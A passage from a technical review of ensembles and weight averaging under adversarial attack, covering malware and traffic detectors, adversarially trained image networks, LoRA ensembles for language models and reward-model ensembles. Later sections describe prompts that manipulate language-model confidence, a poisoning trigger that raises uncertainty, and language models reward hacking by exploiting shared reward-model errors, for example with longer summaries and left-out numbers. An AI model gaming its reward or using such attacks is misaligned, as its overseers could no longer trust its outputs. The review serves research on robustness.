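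Ensembles were not always the best choice under natural shift. Li and colleagues trained on one collection of apps and tested on another, where DeepDrebin's accuracy was 64.0% with one network, 61.8% with the ensemble and 82.7% with variational inference. The ensemble's NLL was better than the single network's (3.43 against 5.52), but variational inference's was far lower, at 0.64. With training apps from 2014 and test apps from the next two years, the ensemble improved three of the four detectors for several months, and then its advantage faded. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) uses the uncertainty of neural-network ensembles to decide which predictions to accept.

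### When disagreement did reveal altered apps

Doan and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2024. They compared an ordinary network with four methods that each average ten predictions: dropout, variational inference, a deep ensemble, and Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which trains ten networks together and pushes their weights apart. They measured how well uncertainty separated altered Android malware from harmless apps.

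One attack produced realistic, working apps, and the other was PGD on the features alone. Both aimed at the label. The limits of 30 and 90 cap the summed change across features, which for yes-or-no features is the number flipped. Scores are AUROC in percent, so 50 is chance, and they use model uncertainty for every method except the single network, which has only entropy:

| Method | Working apps, 30 | Working apps, 90 | PGD, 30 | PGD, 90 |
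|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 69.6 | 52.7 | 13.6 | 12.2 |
| Dropout | 67.9 | 63.1 | 17.7 | 15.9 |
| Variational inference | 76.6 | 74.7 | 18.6 | 16.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.8 | 89.2 | 74.5 | 54.3 |
| SVGD | 98.5 | 97.3 | 97.6 | 97.9 |

The deep ensemble did far better than dropout or variational inference, which supports the view that separate training runs give more useful disagreement than samples around one solution. Under PGD attacks, the methods that stay near one solution were more certain about altered malware than about harmless apps, a pattern similar to the one seen with images. On malicious PDF files, the ensemble scored only 74 to 76.

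Doan and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but their realistic attack is slow to run. They made a set of altered apps from malware that a base network had caught, so the ensemble may have faced apps designed to fool a different model. The PGD scores are a better guide to how the ensemble would handle a determined attacker, and they fell almost to chance as the limit on changes rose. That trend makes the study easier to reconcile with the complete failure Li and colleagues reported, because disagreement within the ensemble can expose modest changes, but an attacker allowed larger ones can remove it.

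SVGD looks much stronger, but its PGD score stayed near 98 while the limit tripled, so the attack may have stopped finding useful changes.

### Newer detectors for network traffic

Some security systems add a rejection step after the classifier. *Comprehensive botnet detection by mitigating adversarial attacks* (2024) tested tree-based detectors on adversarial inputs made against a neural network, retrained the detectors that failed, and added a conformal step that could reject predictions. That step rejected 58.20% of the wrong predictions on one dataset and 98.94% on another. These figures are hard to judge without the share of correct predictions rejected, since a system that rejected every prediction would score 100%.

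Olukola and Rahimi combine the votes of six different kinds of model, including decision trees, logistic regression and one neural network, so theirs isn't a deep ensemble. It uses the same signals, though, namely the entropy of the combined prediction and the variance between models, together with each input's distance from ordinary traffic. Used alone, the signals had AUROCs between 0.138 and 0.549, so none was much better than chance, and at least one usually ranked attacks as less suspicious than other inputs. When the signals were combined using weights learned from examples of the attacks, the detector reached an average AUROC of 0.942 across seven attacks.

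A second set of results casts doubt on the reported AUROC of 0.943 for FGSM inputs. Olukola and Rahimi set the alarm threshold to flag 10% of clean inputs, but at that threshold the system flagged only 2.4% of FGSM inputs and 1.8% of PGD inputs. Flagging 10% of inputs at random would have caught more. A detector that catches 2.4% of attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate can have an AUROC of at most about 0.90.

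The attacks were probably weak as well. PGD with a cap of 0.02 on the change to each feature left an ordinary ensemble 95.9% accurate, but PGD with a cap of 0.02 on the overall change cut its accuracy to 82.6%. Any change within the overall cap is also within the per-feature cap, so unless the two tests used very different samples, the first attack missed changes that would have lowered accuracy further.

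Olukola and Rahimi also tried two white-box attacks designed to lower the detector's suspicion score while causing an error. The more successful one fooled the system 4.2% of the time, and neither lowered the score. The researchers suggest that the signals may be hard to reduce together, but don't claim that this is guaranteed. One attack searched in random directions and the other only approximated the gradient, so a better-optimised attack could still succeed.

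## Does robust training make either method hold up better?

Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool, and averaging their weights late in training usually makes them slightly more accurate under attack. The evidence that ensembles help is weaker, because stronger attacks later broke several that their designers had reported as robust. Adversarial training also makes networks less confident, which can make attacks easier to detect, but few researchers have directly measured the uncertainty of robust ensembles or weight averages.

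### Why adversarially trained networks overfit

For each training image, adversarial training looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights θ to lower that loss:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Networks trained this way resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, using seven-step PGD with a limit of 8/255. Its robust error, or error rate under attack, kept falling on training images but began to rise on test images soon after epoch 60, when the learning rate first dropped. Researchers call this robust overfitting. By the end, robust error was 10.7% on training images and 62.8% on test images. Stopping at the best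 epoch gave 54.6% on test images.

A shortage of data is a likely cause. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 analysis which concluded that learning to resist attacks takes far more examples than learning to classify clean images. The results of Stutz and colleagues fit this explanation, since adding unlabelled images to the training data cut the robust test error to 48.9%, only 5.7 points above the training error.

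Robust overfitting affects confidence as well as accuracy. The average loss on attacked test images rose to around 4, while giving all ten classes equal probability would produce a loss of only 2.3, so the overfitted network was making confident mistakes. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less certain labels, reduced this loss mainly by making the mistakes less confident, and the robust error was still 61.2%.

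### Averaging weights during adversarial training

Ensembles are a common remedy for too little data, but training several networks adversarially takes a lot of compute. Hwang and colleagues used SWA to get some of the benefit from a single run. They started with a network that had already had 100 epochs of adversarial training and averaged its weights after every step over the latest four epochs. At the end of each epoch, they replaced the network's weights with the average and continued training from there. Ordinary SWA uses the average only at the end of training.

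They also made training images that the averaged network misclassified three times as likely to appear in the next epoch. Under white-box, ten-step PGD aimed at the label, an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 had 53.0% accuracy with adversarial training alone, 56.1% with averaging added, and 58.6% with both averaging and the new sampling. Using bootstrap sampling with averaging lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 55.7%, much as bagging hurts ordinary deep ensembles.

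The gain from repeating difficult images needs to be tested with a stronger attack such as AutoAttack, which Hwang and colleagues didn't use. Other methods that emphasise difficult images have done well under PGD but much worse under AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) reports that one such method kept 67.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 46.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 54.0% for standard adversarial training under AutoAttack.

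The same comparison measured the effect of SWA on five kinds of adversarial training. The networks were 34-layer Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and the attacks aimed only at the label, with a limit of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Training method | AutoAttack, no SWA | AutoAttack, SWA | Clean, no SWA | Clean, SWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.35 | 53.98 | 86.88 | 87.02 |
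| TRADES | 53.16 | 54.31 | 85.48 | 85.86 |
| HAT | 53.38 | 54.63 | 87.53 | 86.98 |
| ARoW | 52.95 | 55.21 | 87.60 | 87.59 |
| MART | 50.95 | 48.94 | 84.69 | 78.41 |

TRADES trains on the clean image x and adds a penalty if the prediction changes on its attacked version x̃:

loss = −log p(y | x) + λ · KL(p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x̃))

HAT and ARoW are variations on TRADES, and Yang and colleagues proposed ARoW. MART trains on the attacked image and weights the penalty by 1 − p(y | x), so the penalty counts more for images whose correct label gets a low probability even without an attack.

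SWA added between 1.2 and 2.6 points for every method except MART, which dropped. The drop probably comes from MART's settings, since Yang and colleagues report that MART works poorly with SWA when weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, is at its usual strength. With weaker weight decay, MART with SWA reached 51.84% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.17% on clean images.

These gains are in addition to those from early stopping, because every score is from the checkpoint that did best under ten-step PGD. The researchers chose that checkpoint using test images, so all the scores are slightly optimistic. Stutz and colleagues found a gain of similar size. Averaging cut the robust error from 62.8% to 60.0% at the end of training, and from 54.6% to 53.0% with early stopping, though the second difference is only 16 of their 1,000 test images. Early stopping alone helped much more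 than averaging alone. The averaged network still had a gap of 50 points between its training and test errors.

### Is flatness the reason?

Flatness is a disputed explanation for the gains of ordinary SWA, but in adversarial training it has some theory behind it. Write R for the loss under attack and add random noise ν with variance σ² to every weight. On average, the loss changes by

average of R(θ + ν) − R(θ) ≈ (σ²/2) · Tr(H)

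where H is the matrix of second derivatives of R, and its trace Tr(H) adds up the curvature in all directions. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, derived an upper limit on the robust test loss that contains this term. The limit applies to networks drawn from a normal distribution around the trained weights, which is closer to SWAG than to SWA. When they penalised the trace in the top layer during training, accuracy under attack on ImageNet rose to 48.9%, 2.7 points above the best alternative.

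Stutz and colleagues measured the change in loss directly by moving each layer's weights in random directions by up to half their overall size. Scaling the movement to the weights avoids the objection that rescaling a network can make it look sharper without changing its predictions. Across their models, a larger change in loss correlated with a higher robust test loss, at 0.85. When they searched for the worst direction instead, the correlation was 0.54.

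Weight averaging doesn't fit well with the pattern of flatter solutions having lower robust error. It lowered the robust error but left the average change in loss (lower is flatter) almost the same, at 1.28 compared with 1.21 for the baseline. The flattest solution in the comparison, at 0.28, had a robust error of 58.6%, which was higher than the 54.0% for a data augmentation method that scored 0.49.

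Confidence may explain some of the correlation. A network with larger scores has a higher loss on its mistakes, and its loss also changes more when its weights change. Label smoothing nearly halved the change in loss, from 1.21 to 0.65, but reduced the robust error by only 1.6 points.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies adversarial training with one-step attacks, which saves computation but can suddenly stop producing a robust network. It finds that the training loss is nearly flat along the direction from the robust weights to the failed ones, so low curvature in that loss doesn't guarantee robustness. The paper proposes keeping a running average of the weights and resetting the network to it when a robustness measurement shows a problem. Constantly pulling the weights towards the average at moderate strength ruined training because it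 also undid useful learning.

Weight averaging is now routine well beyond robust training. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) describes exponential moving averages, which give recent weights more influence, as widely used in deep learning. Papers on robust training often call these SWA as well. The version that Wang and colleagues describe is

w̄ ← 0.995 w̄ + 0.005 w

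In this average, a step's influence halves after about 138 more steps, roughly a third of an epoch on CIFAR-10 with the usual batch size of 128. Hwang and colleagues instead weighted four whole epochs equally, so two robust networks "trained with SWA" may have used very different averages.

All these gains are in accuracy, error or loss. None of the studies by Hwang, Yang, Stutz and their colleagues compared calibration or entropy with and without averaging. Even the best network in the table gets about 45% of attacked images wrong, and the results don't show whether those mistakes have low confidence. In 2024, Ledda and colleagues measured the entropy of 23 robust networks, including five that used weight averaging, but the networks also differed in size, design and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of averaging. An averaged network also gives no estimate of model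 uncertainty. Fitting SWAG during adversarial training could provide one, but none of these studies tried it.

### Training members to differ

Several methods try to make an ensemble robust by training its members to have different weaknesses. Pang and colleagues (2019) rewarded members for agreeing on the true class while spreading the remaining probability over different wrong classes. For two members, their diversity score is

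diversity = 1 − cos²φ

where φ is the angle between the two lists of wrong-class probabilities. If one member puts its remaining probability on "dog" and the other on "truck", the score is 1. If both choose "dog", it is 0. The hope is that a change that pushes one member towards "dog" won't push the other the same way. This is the ensemble whose accuracy Tramèr and colleagues cut from 48% to zero. The reward shapes the members' predictions on training images, but an attacker can search the surrounding inputs for a change that defeats them all.

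Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) penalised ensemble members whose input gradients point in similar directions. An attack on one member should then transfer less easily to another. The penalty does little against a white-box attacker, since a step along the average of unrelated gradients still raises every member's loss. The gradients may also become more alike as PGD moves the image.

A more direct approach is to make adversarial inputs for one ensemble member and train the others to classify them correctly. An input that fools the first member should then fail to fool the others. But an attacker who knows all the members can look for a different input that fools them all.

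These methods are therefore better suited to transferred attacks than to white-box ones. In their 2021 review of ensemble defences, Hwang and colleagues knew of only two that outperformed standard adversarial training under strong white-box PGD. Both trained the members together on attacks against the whole ensemble. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues wrote that defences supported only by experiments had all eventually failed, except those based on adversarial training.

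### Ensembles of adversarially trained networks

Another option is to train each member adversarially and average their predictions. Hwang and colleagues point out a dilemma in choosing the training attacks. If each member trains on attacks against itself, the ensemble is never trained on the attacks that would harm it most. If all members train on attacks against the averaged prediction, those attacks are weaker against each individual member, and training on the same altered images makes the members more alike.

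*Strength in Numbers* (2018) reports that training ensemble members together on attacks against the whole ensemble gave more robustness than training each member separately on attacks against itself. But Lee and colleagues had earlier found that separate training gave clearly better ordinary accuracy.

It isn't clear how much such ensembles gain over a single robust network. Hwang and colleagues list an accuracy of 52% under 20-step PGD for the 2018 ensemble of four Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. One network of the same design that they trained themselves reached 56.2%, and their weight-averaged version reached 60.6%. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of five 20-layer networks from another study reached 27.8%, compared with 28.3% for one 18-layer network with averaged weights. One well-trained network can therefore match or beat a robust ensemble with a fraction of the computation. Because the training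 procedures differed, it doesn't follow that combining networks reduces robustness.

Despite its name, ensemble adversarial training, a method from 2017, trains a single network on attacks transferred from several others. According to Hwang and colleagues, it improved robustness to black-box attacks but not to white-box ones.

### "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

One recent design aimed to get robustness from an ensemble without adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built the ensemble inside a single network:

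1. Make four copies of the image at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, add random noise, shifts and colour changes, and feed them to the network together.
2. Train an extra classifier on each of several internal layers. An attack that makes the final layer mistake a dog for a car often leaves the earlier layers' features looking mostly like a dog's.
3. Combine the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one of them.

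Suppose three classifiers give the true class and a wrong class scores of (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 10). The average scores are 1.3 and 3.3, so the one fooled classifier makes the averaged answer wrong. CrossMax first subtracts each classifier's highest score, giving (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−10, 0). It then subtracts the highest value in each class, which is zero for both here. Finally, it takes the median for each class (or, for layers of one network, a value such as the third highest). The medians are 0 and −2, so CrossMax picks the true class. A standard deep ensemble averages probabilities instead of scores, which also limits a single member's influence. It would give the true class a probability of 0.59 here.

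Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tried CrossMax on ten separate 18-layer networks, which is closer to a deep ensemble. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 6/255, CrossMax's accuracy under two of AutoAttack's attacks was 17 times that of ordinary averaging. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, ordinary averaging must have been less than 6% accurate.

For the full method, they reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with a limit of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues trained it with the released code and then strengthened the attack in stages, aiming only at the label. The table gives accuracy in percent on 100 test images:

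| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Same, computed with a plain mean in place of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Also averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Also more draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this and a second attack, for each image | 10.9 | 13.6 |

CrossMax and the random changes made the gradients less useful to an attacker, but the adversarial inputs still existed. The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from computing the attack on a version without CrossMax and then using those images against the real model. This also casts doubt on the result for ten separate networks, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test those.

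A simple check would have shown that the evaluation was weak. The evaluator retrains the last layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial input nearby, then runs the original attack. That attack found one for only 60% of the images.

As another kind of evidence, the original paper reported that attacks on the model produced changes people could recognise, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". Zhang and colleagues reply that robust models often have this property, but models that aren't robust can have it too.

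The attackers also made a mistake in their first version, which allowed changes far beyond the limit because each stage of the attack measured its limit from the previous stage's output. Fort found the bug, and the attackers now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 78% and 51% for a version with added adversarial training, but the attackers' corrected results don't cover it because those models weren't public.

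### Is a robust network's confidence more reliable?

Adversarial training usually makes a network less confident, particularly when it is wrong. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust models with ordinary models with the same architectures. Under white-box PGD aimed at the label, the ordinary CIFAR-10 models were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The robust models were generally less confident when they were wrong, so a confidence threshold could reject many of the attacked images that fooled them.

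Robust models had an average ECE of 0.27 under PGD, compared with 0.68 for ordinary models. These figures are better evidence of the direction of the difference than of its size, because the table also gives ordinary models an average ECE of 0.67 on clean images. That is implausible for accurate and highly confident networks, whose ECE should be close to their error rate.

The robust models did little better than ordinary ones at flagging errors caused by Square Attack. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that robust models overfit to the attacks used in training. Another possible explanation is that Square Attack stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image close to the decision boundary, where any network tends to have low confidence. Ordinary models also kept higher accuracy than robust ones under this attack, which suggests that it was weak.

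The models included one robust ensemble of three pretrained 50-layer networks. It had unusually low confidence in its right answers and comparatively high confidence in its wrong ones. The same design trained without adversarial examples also had unusually low confidence, so adversarial training was probably not the main cause. Averaging lowers confidence, and adversarial training can lower it further, so a robust ensemble may need recalibrating more than a single robust network does.

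*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found a clearer benefit under natural shift, reporting that adversarial training substantially improved calibration on CIFAR-10-C both before and after temperature scaling. Networks trained with a limit on the overall size of the adversarial change to each input had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.105 before scaling and 0.058 after it.

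Text classifiers provide a counterexample. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), an ordinary classifier's average confidence was 97.1% on clean sentences and 86.0% on attacked ones. The confidence of one adversarially trained classifier barely changed under attack, from 99.97% to 99.91%. Extreme confidence, high or low, can also make a classifier look robust because it leaves almost no difference in scores to guide the attack. An attacker can get around this by rescaling the scores first, as Feng and colleagues did.

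### Why adversarial training lowers confidence

Ledda and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for two classes. Suppose that a fraction z of images like x belong to the first class, and that an attacker can lower the probability of the correct class by β. If the network gives the first class a probability of α, its average loss under attack is

−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

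α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the network should output 0.82 instead of 0.9, which raises its entropy from 0.325 to 0.471 nats. Underconfidence lowers the network's loss under attack, so adversarial training can make it underconfident on clean images.

They argue that this also protects the uncertainty estimate. For two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so a network that keeps attacked inputs away from the boundary also limits how much an attacker can raise the entropy. The argument about false confidence is weaker. If the entropy starts higher, an attacker has to lower it more to reach a given value, but there is no limit on how far it can fall. The derivation also treats β as fixed, whereas in a real network it changes with the weights. Cheng and colleagues showed that with more than two classes, an attacker can raise uncertainty a lot without changing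 the predicted label.

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, as Grabinski and colleagues describe it, directly trains the network to be certain on clean images and to give every class equal probability on adversarial ones. With ten classes, the ideal confidence on an attacked image is 0.1, so a confidence threshold can reject it. The network doesn't have to label attacked images correctly, as long as its confidence on them is low. Tramèr argues, though, that reliable rejection is nearly as hard as reliable classification. Strong results therefore need testing with attacks that target confidence as well as the label.

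Other methods train on attacks against calibration. Obadinma and colleagues did this with single networks, as did Emde and colleagues. Ledda and colleagues note that robust models with a principled measure of model uncertainty are hard to find, because few adversarial training researchers use Bayesian models.

### The price

Robust training lowers accuracy on clean images. Yang and colleagues put the accuracy of ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 at about 96%, while the best network in their SWA comparison reached 87.6%. Accuracy falls further when networks are trained against larger changes. An 18-layer network trained with TRADES classified 88.3% of clean images correctly with a training limit of 4/255, 82.3% with 8/255 and 76.5% with 12/255.

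The loss in accuracy also affects selective prediction. Grabinski and colleagues found that robust and ordinary CIFAR models ranked their right answers above their wrong ones about equally well on clean images. A robust model makes more errors with similar ranking, so it should have a worse AURC on those images.

Average accuracy can also hide much lower accuracy on some classes. A TRADES network that Yang and colleagues tested was 85.7% accurate on clean images overall but 67.1% on its worst class. Under ten-step PGD, its overall accuracy was 57.4% and its worst-class accuracy was 27.1%.

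Ten-step PGD adds ten forward and backward passes to every training step, so adversarial training takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. Training an ensemble of five robust networks would take about 55 times as much as training one ordinary network, and each prediction would still require running all five. SWA adds little computation beyond its usual update of the batch-normalisation statistics. Hwang and colleagues found that clean images work about as well as attacked ones for that update, which avoids attacking the training set again.

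## Do the methods hold up in language models and the reward models that train them?

Deep ensembles and SWAG are harder to run on language models than on smaller models, because a single copy of a language model can fill its hardware's memory. Versions that need less memory and computation often improve a language model's probabilities on ordinary questions, but nobody seems to have tested them against adversarial prompts. There is more evidence from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. An ensemble of reward models is harder to exploit than a single one, but its members share errors, and training tends to steer the language model toward answers that exploit them.

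### Members that share most of their weights

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). On a multiple-choice question, rescaling the probabilities of the answer letters to sum to one lets them serve as a classifier's output, so the usual calibration measures apply.

Developers often adapt a pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the pretrained weights W\* unchanged and trains only a small correction, called an adapter:

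W = W\* + αBA

B and A are thin matrices and α is a fixed scale. If W\* is 5,000 by 5,000, it has 25 million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 5,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 5,000, so the adapter has 80,000 weights.

In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) built deep ensembles out of adapters for LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion weights and takes up 25 gigabytes. Each adapter takes up 30 megabytes, so five members need just over 25 gigabytes instead of 125. Computation falls much less, because each adapter changes the signals throughout the model, so five members still need five passes.

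The members of an adapter ensemble have fewer sources of variation than those of an ordinary deep ensemble, because they all start from the same pretrained model and, with B starting at zero, make identical predictions before fine-tuning. The random starting values in A help them diverge during fine-tuning. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues found that five adapters usually had better accuracy and a lower ECE than one. Some of the overconfidence that the ensemble reduced came from fine-tuning. On a set of commonsense questions, the pretrained model was well calibrated but often wrong, while a single fine-tuned adapter was more accurate but overconfident when it was wrong.

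Training only a small adapter can improve calibration, even without averaging. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) found that in most of its experiments, one network with an adapter was better calibrated than an ensemble of 16 fully separate networks. Raising the adapter's rank too far made calibration worse.

### SWAG on adapters

SWAG also becomes affordable when it records only the adapter weights. With the sizes above, its usual 22 vectors would take up about 0.7 gigabytes, compared with 550 for the whole model. Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, tried this on LLaMA-2-7B. They drew 15 networks from each SWAG distribution and used five training runs for each ensemble. The table gives their results on science questions like those used in fine-tuning, and on law questions after fine-tuning on a different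 task:

| Method | Science: accuracy | NLL | ECE | Law: accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 78.3% | 0.68 | 0.083 | 34.4% | 1.40 | 0.152 |
| Ensemble | 77.5% | 0.67 | 0.066 | 34.0% | 1.40 | 0.158 |
| SWA | 82.7% | 1.06 | 0.142 | 40.4% | 2.39 | 0.331 |
| MultiSWA | 83.7% | 0.74 | 0.096 | 42.4% | 1.71 | 0.223 |
| SWAG | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.065 | 40.1% | 1.64 | 0.201 |
| MultiSWAG | 83.7% | 0.53 | 0.064 | 42.5% | 1.42 | 0.139 |

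SWA made the model more accurate but much more overconfident. On the science questions, sampling from SWAG removed most of that added overconfidence, and MultiSWAG gave the best probabilities. On the law questions, no method had an NLL below 1.39, which is what a model would get by giving each of the four options a probability of 1/4. SWA's NLL was far higher.

The ordinary ensemble barely improved on one adapter, which surprised Onal and colleagues because Wang and colleagues had found clear gains. This may be because the single adapter was less overconfident to begin with, so averaging had less to correct. The ensemble was still the best at recognising questions from unfamiliar tasks.

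More recent work hasn't settled which method is best. Ensembles of separately fine-tuned adapters remain a standard comparison, as in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026). *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compares its method with an ensemble of checkpoints from one run, which takes less compute. On the task used for fine-tuning, accuracy was 77.7% with one adapter, 78.2% with the checkpoint ensemble and 81.6% with the new method. On engineering questions, the single adapter did best at 41.2%, followed by the checkpoint ensemble at 38.7% and the new method at 37.5%.

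### Prompts that change a model's confidence

A short instruction can make a language model's uncertainty less informative. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested 19 measures of uncertainty on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, using trivia and school mathematics questions. To attack the models' confidence, they began each prompt with a request to answer with conviction and avoid hesitation. For GPT-4o-mini, an automated search chose the wording.

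Typing errors and earlier conversation did little harm to most measures, but the request for confidence made many of them worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Measures based on token probabilities worsened most on GPT-4o-mini. Measures that compare several sampled answers to the same question worsened less, perhaps because a confident tone doesn't make contradictory answers agree.

None of the 19 measures used an adapter ensemble or SWAG. Sampled answers come from one set of weights, so their resilience is little evidence of how separately trained adapters would respond. If the pretrained model that the adapters share reacts strongly to such a request, they may all become more confident together.

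Other attacks increase uncertainty. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) alters prompts, or adds optimised strings to them, to lower the confidence a model expresses in words. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) instead poisons a model during training so that a trigger in a multiple-choice question sharply raises the model's uncertainty without changing its chosen answer.

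### Why training puts pressure on a reward model

A reward model gives an answer y to a prompt x a single score, r(x, y). It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model preferred one, and usually treats the probability of that preference as

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Developers use the scores in two main ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely, often with the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm.

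Both methods favour good answers, but also answers that the reward model overrates. Quality typically rises with the score at first, then falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. A reward model may therefore predict existing preferences well and still fail as a training target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that it must also be reliable on the kinds of answers that optimisation will produce.

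### Penalising disagreement

An ensemble might protect against reward hacking if an answer that fools one reward model doesn't fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores of five reward models:

- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement

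Suppose a language model can give three answers, and λ is 0.5:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad, fools one reward model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad, fools all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If only the first two answers are available, the mean picks the bad one and the other two rules pick the good one. All three rules rank the last answer highest.

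The reward models had the same pretrained weights and training data but different random seeds. Coste and colleagues measured true quality with a much larger "gold" reward model, which also supplied the training preferences. In some tests, they reversed a quarter of these preferences to imitate disagreement among human raters.

The reward models had 44 million weights, and best-of-n sampling chose from up to 12,500 answers. Ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, or by about 75% with the reversed preferences. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold scale, so the shape of the curves is better evidence. With reversed preferences, the gold score eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used the lowest score or the variance penalty.

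Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

Later work reduced the computing resources such ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one reward model with three output layers, which reached a gold score under PPO similar to that of three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in their output layers. Output layers that share the same internal features tend to give similar scores when those features are wrong.

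### Errors that every member shares

Results on human preferences were less hopeful. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models of the same design with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. They could then compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

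Scores from different reward models are hard to combine because the training loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Scores of 103 and 101 fit a preference exactly as well as 1 and −1. Two models could give the same difference between two answers but seem to disagree because one adds 100 to every score. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

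All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining picked different ones more than half the time on both summarisation and dialogue. Combining models with different pretraining improved best-of-n sampling for summaries. A larger reward model rated the chosen summary higher than one from the original language model in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning, and 90% with one that varied in pretraining.

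Models trained with reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all the ensemble members shared. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five such errors, all of which appeared with the ensemble as well as with its individual members. In one dialogue test, about half of the model's answers used a list format after training against the ensemble, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

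Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates tend to be high near the boundary between good and bad answers but too low far from the training data. If raters slightly preferred longer summaries, every reward model may learn that longer is better and apply that rule to lengths outside the training data. The members then all give a high score to an answer that no rater would have liked.

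*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes a different failure, in which a language model trained on an ensemble's mean score quickly learns to produce answers that some members, but not all, score too highly. The members disagree strongly on these answers, so a variance penalty should help, but it would not prevent the lists and long summaries.

### What the scores can't reveal

No calculation on judges' scores alone can separate an answer's true quality from an error that all the judges share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) treats each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Raising the quality by any amount h and lowering every judge's error by h leaves all the scores unchanged. If four judges each give an answer 8, its quality could be 8 with no error, or 5 with a shared error of 3.

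If the errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of the mean score's error = σ² (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1) / J

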